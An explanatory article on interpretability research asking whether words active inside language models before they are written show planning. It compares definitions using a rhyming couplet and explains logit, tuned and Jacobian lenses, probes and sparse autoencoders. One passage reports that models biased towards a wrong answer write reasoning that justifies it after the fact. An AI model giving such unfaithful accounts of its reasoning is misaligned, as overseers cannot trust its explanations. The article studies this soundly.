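# Do unspoken candidate words inside a language model show that it plans its answers, and how can this be tested?

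## What happens inside a language model before a word appears?

A large language model, the kind of program behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text one small piece at a time and carries out a long calculation before each piece. Since about 2020, researchers have been building tools that translate parts of this calculation into words. Some of these words never appear in the model's text, and others appear only later. For example, when a model completes a rhyming couplet, the rhyme word can be active inside it before it has written the first word of the second line. Whether such a word counts as a plan depends on where in the calculation it turns up and what it does there.

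### How a model gets from one token to the next

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a special character such as a line break, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

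When a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of Texas is", it first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. If each word is one token, this gives five lists, one per position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them.

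The adding matters. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture that much later work relies on: every token position has a running total, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing of its own. It is a channel through which an early layer can pass information to a much later one, since whatever a layer has added stays in the total unless another layer actively removes it. The numbers in the stream at one layer and one token are the activation there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) condenses the work of a layer into one line:

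$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here *h* is the activation for token *i* after layer *l*. The added term *f* comes from the layer's feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The other added term, *a*, comes from the layer's attention, which moves information between positions. An appendix to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) specifies that attention can reach the current position and all earlier ones, but not later ones.

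Attention is the only way "Texas" can affect what happens at "is", and it carries information only from earlier words to later ones. The activation at "Texas" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "was", because nothing at that position can depend on later words. If a trace of "Austin" appears at "Texas", the model produced it without access to the rest of the sentence.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the activation at the last position, here "is", by a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A simple routine then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "Austin", the program appends "Austin" to the text and runs the model again to get the next token, a process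 called autoregressive generation.

When a language model moves to the next token, it keeps only the text so far and the activations at earlier positions, which it can read through attention. If it plans, it must either store the plan in those activations or work it out again at every token.

### Earlier layers and earlier words

"Before the word appears" can now mean two quite different things, and it's easy to slide from one to the other.

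"Before" can mean in an earlier layer at the same token. At "is", the activation at first encodes little more than the word "is", but by the last layer the unembedding converts it to "Austin". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked this change in four openly available models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and used a lens, a tool that turns an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of vocabulary words, to get each layer's best guess at the next token. In Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the first layer's guesses were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. The top-ranked word in an early layer may therefore be only a default guess.

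In higher layers, the words can be intermediate results in a calculation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Their lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way up the layers, then 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The model wrote neither 21 nor 42. These unspoken numbers helped produce the answer, but it would be wrong to say that the model was planning to write them. All of these steps happen while the model calculates a single token, so even a word that appears in the middle layers and is then written has appeared early only within that calculation.

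The other meaning of "before" is further left in the text. Go back to "Texas", with "is" still unwritten. Could "Austin" be there already? For some facts, something of the kind does happen. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, took activations at the names of people, countries and other things in the open model OLMo-3-7B. The names stood in a neutral prompt of the form "France is known for", so nothing had asked about capitals. Even so, the right capital was among their lens's top five words for 42% of 24 countries. (For 942 people, the father's name made the top five about 1% of the time, so a name by no means brings every fact along with it.)

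The two meanings also interact, since information can appear early in the text and still come into use only in late layers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, separated information about an entity (Texas) from information about what the prompt asks of it (its capital). It reports that the entity information is available at the entity's own token from the earliest layers, but begins to control the output only after attention has carried it to the final token. There it takes effect 10 to 16 of the tested layers later than the information about what the prompt asks.

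A candidate word raises the question of planning ahead only if it is active earlier in the text than the point where the model writes it, and even then the short factual prompt is a poor example. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the same sentence to make this point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Even if "Austin" is active at "Texas", and deleting it there stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the next word to write is still "is", which a model can predict without any idea of what the capital of Texas is. "Austin" would then have no influence on the words that come before it. A rhyme is a more interesting example, because a line has to lead up to its last word.

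### Why training leaves the question open

In the main phase of training, a program shows the model existing text and computes a penalty, the loss, at every position. The less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to reduce the loss. Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for having a word ready ten tokens early. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that, given such a task, one might think a model would purely improvise its rhymes, looking for a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

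The loss at "Austin" also changes the weights that produced the earlier activation at "Texas", because attention drew on that activation to predict "Austin" and the adjustment runs back along the same path. A 2023 forum post, *how llms are and are not myopic*, explains that training therefore shapes each activation both to predict its own next token and to be useful at later positions. Where capacity is short, the model may give up a little accuracy on the next token for more accuracy later. In the post's example, a model begins to retrieve the Eiffel Tower's location as soon as it processes "The Eiffel Tower", although the next word is almost certainly "is". A later comment under the post adds that models such as OpenAI's o1 also go through reinforcement learning on their written reasoning, which can reward a token for what it makes possible later. This puts more direct pressure on those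 models to look ahead.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two ways a model's computation at one token could help it predict later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though this makes the present prediction somewhat worse. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the present prediction needs, and this happens to be useful later as well. To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at a later token could not change the activations at earlier ones. How much worse a myopic model predicts than an ordinary one is a measure of how much the ordinary model pre-caches.

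Normally trained models learned an artificial task that required advance work, or pre-caching, while myopic ones failed almost completely. On ordinary English, the difference was slight for the small model GPT-2. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not use any earlier token. GPT-2 therefore kept nearly all the benefit of context without pre-caching. The gap widened as models grew, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, so the result gives reason to expect more pre-caching in them, but it doesn't measure how much.

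Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much bigger gap, 2.53 against 3.29, in very small models trained on simple children's stories. This gap isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because Rofin's team blocked the training signal a little more thoroughly, also preventing a later token's loss from improving how attention reads earlier positions. Some of the gap may come from that difference.

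Their paper adds a third route, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions will also run at others, including ones where it doesn't help predict the next token or any later one. A word can therefore be active early in a text even if it has no use in that text.

Rofin and colleagues then examined which parts of the activations in a finished model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, help most to predict tokens further ahead. These tended to be the parts that matter for the immediate next token, more than the parts that influence later tokens. The researchers take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs over implicit planning, which seems fair for ordinary text. But the result is an average over many features and passages, so a mechanism used only when a line has to rhyme would hardly show up in it.

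Training allows a model to plan but does not require it to, so researchers have to look inside a particular model to find out whether it planned a particular word.

### Reading and intervening

One of the two ways researchers study a model's activations is to read them, which means deriving words or labels from an activation without changing the model. Researchers use lenses and probes to do this. Probes are small separate models that they train to predict some property from activations. A third tool, the trained dictionary, breaks activations into features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to stand for one concept, such as Texas.

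Researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing what the model then writes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation, while activation patching replaces it with the matching activation from another run.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Inside the model, they found features for "Texas", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. That alone would show only that "Texas" was decodable, meaning that a tool could recover it. But when they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the unspoken word was a step in producing the answer.

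An unspoken word inside a model can be an intermediate step between layers in computing the next token. It is harder to tell whether a word is a plan when it appears many tokens before the model could write it. The word might be steering the text towards itself. It might also be information computed for the current token that happens to help with later ones, a by-product of shared weights, or an association that the prompt triggered but that has no effect on the later text.

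## What would make an unspoken word part of a plan?

In everyday use, a plan comes before an action and shapes it. To apply this idea to a language model, researchers need a criterion they can check in the model's activations. Several groups published such criteria in 2025 and 2026. Most of these criteria build on the rhyme experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, in which changing a word inside Claude 3.5 Haiku at the end of one line could change much of the next line. The criteria overlap but differ in places, so the same result can count as planning in one paper and not in another.

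### One couplet, four outcomes

An invented couplet makes the differences easier to see. A model receives the first line, ending in a line break, and writes the second:

> The captain stared across the bay,
> Watching the last ship sail away.

Suppose a probe finds "away" at the line break, before the model has written "Watching". The researchers then replace "away" at that position with the representation of "free" and let the model write the line again.

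In the idle version, the model writes the same line as before, so "away" could be decoded at the line break but had no effect from there. In the last-word version, the model writes "Watching the last ship sail free", and only the ending changes. In the whole-line version, it writes "Glad that his ship at last was free", and the words leading up to "free" change too.

In the two-candidate version, the probe finds both "away" and "grey" at the line break, and the model writes the line ending in "away". When the researchers suppress "away", the model writes "Beneath a sky of winter grey". When they suppress "grey", it still writes the original line.

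### Definitions that look at the words in between

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning. Given a prompt of *n* tokens, the model must have a representation of some token or concept *t* that

1. causes the model to write *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, and
2. causes the model to write a context that licenses *t*.

The requirement on *k* excludes the next token, which any language model must represent to write it. "Licenses" means that the context allows for the word. In one example, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The article "an" licenses "accountant" but not "banker". They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning, since the model has to work back from the word to what must come before it.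 The last-word version of the couplet meets only the first condition, so it isn't planning under this definition.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but divides them differently. Forward planning means that the model creates a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a later goal token. Backward planning means that the model uses this representation to generate the intermediate words. Forward planning in this sense doesn't require an effect on the final word, so even the idle "away" would count, though it wouldn't under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. A further definition, of "successful" planning, requires that the representation help cause the goal token and that the intermediate words make that token more likely. Maar and colleagues look for evidence of both forward and backward planning before they speak of implicit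 planning, their term for planning that takes place in activations rather than in written text. They reach the same conclusion about the couplet as Hanna and Ameisen, even though "forward planning" means something different in each paper.

The phrase "properties of a later goal token" could also cover a plan for a sound. A model might represent only that the line should rhyme with "bay", without favouring any word. A lens that lists vocabulary words might show this plan only as various rhyming words. At the level of sound, the two-candidate version involves one plan throughout, since "away" and "grey" both rhyme with "bay".

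To check whether the intermediate words lead to the goal, Maar and colleagues delete the first line and the last word and let the model complete what is left. Given only "Watching the last ship sail", a model will probably write "away", although there is no longer a first line to rhyme with. This result alone does not show that the representation at the line break helped select the intermediate words, because they would lead to "away" just as well in the last-word version, where it did not. Maar and colleagues therefore repeat the test on lines that the model wrote while they steered it towards a new rhyme, and check whether those lines lead to the new rhyme instead.

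Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give the most formal version. They work with features from a trained dictionary, each at a particular layer and token position. Let *y*ₙ be the token that the model is about to write and *y*ₘ a token that it writes later. A feature counts as a "future-token encoding" if, when the researchers multiply its direction by the unembedding matrix, *y*ₘ is among the top-scoring tokens. It has "precursor influence" if subtracting a multiple of that direction from the residual stream, and letting the model write on from there, has three effects:

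1. the next token *y*ₙ changes,
2. at least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ changes, and
3. *y*ₘ disappears from the text.

A model is planning when the same feature meets both criteria. The whole-line version meets them because "Watching" changes to "Glad", the words after it change, and "away" no longer appears. The last-word version does not meet both because the next token stays the same.

This demand is weaker in one respect than those of the other two papers, because the intermediate words only have to change, not necessarily in a way that helps. If suppressing "away" gave "Seeing the final ship sail today", all three effects would be present, even though "Seeing" and "final" prepare for "today" no better than the original words did. Similar cases occurred when Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards new rhymes. The intermediate words changed too, but they did not clearly make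 the new rhyme easier to reach. Almost any disturbance early in a line can alter the words after it, so the stricter demand seems better.

The definition is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's in another respect. Read literally, it excludes a case where "an" is the next token and "accountant" follows directly, because there is no token between them that could change. This may be an oversight, since Nainani and colleagues also write that their criteria work at any distance.

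The researchers also use a "can't say" category for two kinds of result. In the first, the target word already appears in the prompt. In the second, steering reduces the output to nonsense, so it is unclear whether they removed a plan or just broke the model.

### Definitions of a place and of kinds of evidence

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) defines two kinds of location in a model, but doesn't define a plan. A token position and layer hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can recover the later rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They are a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activation there with one from a run with a different target rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme. Neither definition gives a numerical threshold for "substantially".

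They measure success by the share of completions that end in the new rhyme, regardless of the words before it. By that measure, the line break in the last-word version would count as a causally active planning site, although Hanna and Ameisen would see no planning in that version. Activation patching also overwrites everything at a position, so in the two-candidate version it would replace "away" and "grey" together and couldn't show which of them had been guiding the line.

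Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims that people tend to treat as one, without defining planning itself. Prospective content is internal information about possible later states. Prospective processing covers the operations that build, update or organise this information. Prospective guidance of choice means that the information contributes causally to the final action. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Sion designed the scheme for models choosing between two routes through a small graph, so applying it to a rhyme means stretching it a little to treat the final word as the "choice".

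Under this scheme, the idle version shows content at most, and only if the researchers have ruled out other ways the probe could have succeeded. The last-word and whole-line versions also show guidance. No version shows processing, because none reveals how "away" came to be present at the line break. The model might have worked it out there from several possible endings, or retrieved it as a stock rhyme for "bay".

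| | Idle | Last word only | Whole line | Two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | No | No | Planning | Planning, for "away" |
| Maar and colleagues (successful planning) | No | No | Planning | Planning, for "away" or its sound |
| Nainani and colleagues | No | No | Planning | Planning, for "away" |
| Ma and Rui | Planning-compatible only | Active planning site | Active planning site | Active planning site, word unclear |
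| Sion | Content | Content and guidance | Content and guidance | Content for both words, guidance from "away" |

The unused "grey" can't satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, because the model never writes it, and Nainani and colleagues consider only tokens that the model goes on to generate. But if the researchers suppress "away", "grey" may well qualify in the new run, even though nothing about "grey" at the line break has changed. Whether "grey" counts as planned therefore depends on what happens to "away".

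*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead measures only how much information a model keeps about unused continuations, which it calls branch awareness. The paper compresses activations into a small set of codes and measures their mutual information, meaning how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. This could show that "grey" was present, but not that it had any effect. The definitions in the first three rows of the table also do not cover a plan that the model follows and then drops. For example, a model might open with "Beneath a sky" because "grey" was active, then end the line on some other word. A definition that requires the planned word to appear in the text would exclude this case.

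### Other explanations for the same word

All these definitions start from a readout, and a readout of "away" at the line break can come about without any plan.

"Away" may just be a likely word, since ships sail away and many verses end with it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict numbers far ahead, but the task involves no planning. If "away" is just a likely word, a guess from the text alone should do about as well as the probe. Changing the representation at the line break should also make little difference, since the model can arrive at the same word again later. Hanna and Ameisen found roughly this with animals in short stories. In some models, a probe could often predict which animal the next sentence would introduce, but when they replaced the final-position activations with those from another prompt, the model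 wrote that prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

Breadcrumbs are harder to separate from a plan. At the line break, the model might represent a man looking out at departing ships because this helps it to predict "Watching", and later use the same information to predict "away". Because the model uses this information, an intervention on it can change the last word, so the last-word version is compatible with breadcrumbs. If breadcrumbs are the explanation, the information helps to predict the next token, and computing it doesn't make that prediction any worse. Wu and colleagues estimated how much worse GPT-2 predicts the next token because it also computes information for later ones, and found the difference tiny. A second model, which read its earlier activations from the ordinary one and so could use all its own computation for the next token, had a loss only 0.02 lower.

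Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a breadcrumb can also be part of a plan, although Rofin and colleagues contrast breadcrumbs with "implicit planning". If a representation of "free" makes the model open the line with "Glad", it helps to predict the next token, and the backward condition requires this kind of help.

A model can pre-cache without planning in this sense. In Wu's artificial task, the model computed the sine of each number it received because a later sum might need it. Storing the sine was useful preparation, but the numbers were random, so the stored value could not have influenced anything that came before its use. Evidence that a model does little pre-caching therefore counts against one kind of preparation but leaves open whether a rhyme word guides the words before it.

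A simpler possibility is that the unspoken word echoes the prompt. The first line ends in "bay", so a tool that finds "-ay" words just afterwards may be picking up the sound the model has just read. If the first line had contained "away", we could learn almost nothing from the readout, which is why Nainani and colleagues put such cases under "can't say". An echo should depend on the words of the prompt and not on the task, so it should appear just as strongly when the model is told to write a second line that doesn't rhyme.

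Ma and Rui raise the possibility of passive accumulation, in which attention copies information about "bay" to the line break but no later computation uses it there. If so, a probe will succeed at the line break, but patching there will have no effect, while patching at "bay" will change the rhyme. They found this pattern in all but one of the models they tested.

In training, a probe may learn to infer the target word from other clues in the activation rather than detect it directly. If every couplet in its training set that ended in "bay" continued with either "away" or "grey", a probe that could detect one of them could identify the other by elimination. Sion found this problem with unchosen routes. A control that identified the chosen state and picked the remaining one beat the probe that tried to detect the unchosen state directly. If the probe is reconstructing the word, a control given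 the same clues should match it, and the probe should fail when researchers change the target but keep the clues fixed. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their artificial task by using a linear probe to detect the sine of a number, which the probe could not compute from the number itself.

### Post-hoc processing

The last rival explanation is post-hoc processing, which is activity that reflects an answer already fixed, without helping to choose it or the words that lead to it. Activity can be post-hoc even if it is recorded before the model writes anything. As Sion points out, "pre-output" means only that a recording precedes the response, not that it precedes every internal commitment. In the couplet, the model might settle on "away" while processing "bay" and carry a trace of it to the line break, where nothing uses it. Changing the trace should then have no effect, while an intervention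 at "bay" should alter both the ending and the trace.

Under the second half of the definition, an unspoken word can also be part of a plan if it shapes the words that lead to the answer. Suppose again that the model settles on "away" at "bay", but that the copy at the line break then shapes "Watching the last ship sail". The copy comes too late to help choose "away", but it is still part of a plan, and not post-hoc processing, because it guides the words leading to an answer that is already fixed.

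The terms "planning" and "post-hoc" become more confusing when a model writes out its reasoning. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning that justifies that answer. People commonly call such reasoning post-hoc, because the answer came before the reasons. Maar and colleagues cite the same behaviour as evidence of planning, because the model must represent the suggested answer before it writes an explanation that leads up to it. Both descriptions can be right, because "post-hoc" describes the written argument and "planning" describes the role of the internal answer that shaped it. Under the definition used here, an internal answer would be post-hoc processing only if it had no influence on the explanation.

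### What no definition requires

Hanna and Ameisen introduce planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal, and Nainani and colleagues describe it as the use of "intentional processes". Their formal criteria omit both ideas and test only what a representation encodes and what it causes. A feature for "accountant" can meet these criteria by making "an" more likely and then "accountant" more likely, even though nothing in the feature marks the word as intended. Hanna and Ameisen add that these features seem simply to represent the word, and not specifically in planning contexts.

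Saying that the model deliberates would be a much stronger claim. According to Sion, deliberation may involve examining possible outcomes, evaluating them and choosing by comparison. The two-candidate version might look like deliberation without being it. The sound of "bay" could activate both "away" and "grey", and the model could use the more strongly activated word without ever comparing the lines they would lead to. For the same reason, it would take separate evidence to show that the model searches, meaning that it tries out several second lines internally and keeps the best.

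Maar and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to plan may be modest. They discuss the objection that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning by itself. They reply that models could still plan in a simpler, heuristic way, as people do when they speak, and that a rhyming line doesn't need much more than that.

None of the definitions requires awareness. Sion notes that a computation can represent future consequences without any subjective experience, and none of the criteria depends on whether the model could report its plan. The "goal" in these papers is only a token, a concept or a rhyme. A model that steers every word of its second line towards the rhyme "away" meets the strictest definition, even if it has no goal beyond the end of the line.

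## How are unspoken candidate words read out, and what does a readout mean?

An activation is a set of numbers with no words attached, so researchers need a rule to turn it into words. Several rules exist, and they can give different words for the same activation. Therefore, what finding "away" at a line break means depends partly on which rule the researchers used.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

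The simplest tool, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It takes the step that turns a model's final activation into word scores and applies it to an activation from a middle layer, as though the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, "norm" is a rescaling step the model applies just before its output, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The lens is named after the logits, which are the scores before the softmax.

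The logit lens needs no training. It works well in late layers, where few additions are still to come, but often returns gibberish in earlier ones. Later layers also rearrange information, so the direction that represents "spider" in an early layer may differ from the one the unembedding matrix maps to "spider".

*J-Space* (2026), a walk-through on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares two readout methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The newer Jacobian lens showed "spiders" by layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24.

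The tuned lens tries to fix the problem by learning a translation for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ until the lens matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the next token but poor at finding words that the model doesn't write. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. The answer to one prompt was "red", which the model reached by way of "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the layers, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

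In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens hardly used the activation. Its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. The tuned lens also recovered almost none of the expected rhyme words at the line breaks of couplets, where the next token carries little information about the rhyme.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is meant to show what a model would become more likely to write if an activation changed slightly. For a single text, a table of derivatives called a Jacobian describes this effect. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final-layer activation changes as one number in the present activation changes. The final-layer activation can be at the same token or any later one, because attention carries the change forward.

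Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The position of the present activation is $t$, the same or a later position is $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and texts. The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then convert it in the usual way:

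$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens again.

Suppose a toy model has activations of two numbers, a vocabulary of three words and no rescaling step. Its unembedding matrix has rows (0, 1) for "away", (1, 0) for "grey" and (½, ½) for "the". At the line break of the couplet about the ship, the activation in a middle layer is (2, 1).

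The logit lens multiplies each row by the activation, number by number, and adds up the products. "Grey" scores 2, "the" 1.5 and "away" 1, so "grey" ranks first.

For the Jacobian lens, suppose that two sample texts gave the first two tables below, and the third is their average:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

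The bottom-left entries show how much the first number of the present activation affects the second number of the final one. A small increase in the first number raises the second by the same amount in the first text and by three times as much in the second text. Multiplying $J$ by (2, 1) gives (2, 4). Now "away" scores 4, "the" 3 and "grey" 2, which the softmax turns into 67%, 24% and 9%. In this model, the later layers usually move the content of the first number to the second, where the unembedding matrix decodes it as "away". The logit lens gave "grey" because it decoded the activation before this move.

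Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request. His *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) explains why derivatives work better here than a trained translation. When a model represents basketball, later layers compute many related things, and a trained translation learns to predict those too. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off this further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains.

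Nanda also explains that counting effects on later tokens helps because a model may look up a fact well before it needs it. For example, it may look up basketball at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and a lens that measures only effects on the next token can easily miss this. In the paper's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present token did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the full version's measured advantage seems to come from including later tokens.

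### What a lens score measures

The matrix $J$ is the same for every text. Suppose that, in this couplet, a later layer discards the first number of the toy activation. That number then can't lead the model to write "away", but the lens still gives "away" 67% because $J$ is an average over other texts.

The 67% for "away" is useful mainly for ranking it against other words by how strongly an activation like this one tends to push a model towards writing them, now or later. It isn't the probability that "away" comes next, or that it comes at all. The score also doesn't indicate when the word might appear, because the average combines effects on the current token with effects on much later ones.

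In their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call this deliberate averaging conceptually central to the method. In their view, it separates what a model is generally ready to report from what happens to appear in its output in one context. But this also means that a lens score describes a general disposition to say a word. It doesn't predict whether the model will say the word in the text at hand, or show that the model plans to. Only an intervention, such as swapping one rhyme word for another, can show that the word guides the text.

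Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how a disposition can stay dormant. They told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. Then they added the "lightning" direction to the activations throughout the user's message. (Each word's direction, or lens vector, is its row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$.) The model didn't write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it reported the thought. Across 100 concepts, it reported the added one in most trials.

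Several words in a readout may also not be separate candidates. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the first word of a list, "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words of a list came from a single category, nearly all of them appeared in the top 25 in at least one layer within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read appeared at a time. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category, and that the lens displayed this as many words from the category. For similar reasons, Dehaene and Naccache doubt that the paper's estimate of about 25 active lens vectors per position means 25 separate ideas. Many rhyming words at a line break could likewise come from a single rhyme sound.

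### Fourteen categories

Gurnee and colleagues first checked that lens scores are related to what a model says. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, countries or animals, and then to name it in one word. They applied the lens at the colon, the last token before the answer.

One comparison ranked ten candidate answers in each category by lens score and by the model's output score for the next token. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was typically high, and it rose in later layers. The lens scores of unspoken candidates were therefore informative too, since a sport that ranked higher in the lens was usually one that the model was more likely to name.

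In one run, the lens showed "Soccer" and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the strengths of the Soccer and Rugby directions in the activation at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

The same operation in the toy model shows what such a swap does. The lens vector for "away" is (2, 0) and the one for "grey" is (0, 2). The activation (2, 1) contains one unit of the first and half a unit of the second. Exchanging the amounts gives half a unit of "away" and one unit of "grey", which makes the activation (1, 2). The lens scores for "away" and "grey" change from 4 and 2 to 2 and 4. In general, if $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors, the swap is

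$$c = V^{+}h,\qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ (the pseudoinverse) finds the two amounts $c$ and $\sigma$ exchanges them. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, everything in the activation that lies outside these two directions stays as it was.

In the larger version of the experiment, the new item was never among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap. After the swap, it reached the top five in 88% of trials. That is a large jump, though an item in the top five is not always the one the model names.

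Lens vectors are derived from effects on output, so some success was expected. The researchers therefore also obtained each concept's direction in another way. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into a lens component, which was its best approximation as a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

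The researchers repeated the swaps with each component, scaled to the same size. The lens component brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. Even that 5% seems to have depended on the lens directions, because the remainder had no effect when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values in all layers.

This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens finds directions that control what Sonnet 4.5 names. It provides little evidence about whether the model plans, because the researchers took the reading immediately before the answer, where the model's output probabilities already rank the candidates. The experiment is more useful as a check on the lens, which researchers can then apply at earlier positions where output probabilities don't help.

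### Probes, dictionaries and written descriptions

Lenses use the model's vocabulary as their list of possible labels, while researchers choose the labels for a probe. A linear probe computes a score $w\cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples such as lines that end in "away" and lines that don't. Researchers can use a probe to look for a rhyme sound or any other property, but only if they thought to label it.

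Dictionary methods let the labels come later. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a limited number of parts:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry in the list $f$ is the activity of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total activity in $f$, so that only a few features out of perhaps millions are active at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

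These features have no labels, so researchers usually name each one after what the texts that activate it most have in common, which can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that was active on passages about neutron capture, a graph-algorithms conference and the Hubble constant, which would naturally suggest the label "technical prose". When they ran the feature's direction through the Jacobian lens, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature turned out to respond also to hoax and April Fools' science papers.

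A feature with a clear word label may not mean that the model is about to write that word. Some features mostly promote one next token. Others respond to an idea. For example, a feature whose top words were "limits" and "limit" was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where "limit" was not about to follow. Most features have no clear word label. Excluding those that promote the next token, at most about 15% of the features in a layer had a sharply peaked lens readout, and the rest mainly related to syntax and bookkeeping.

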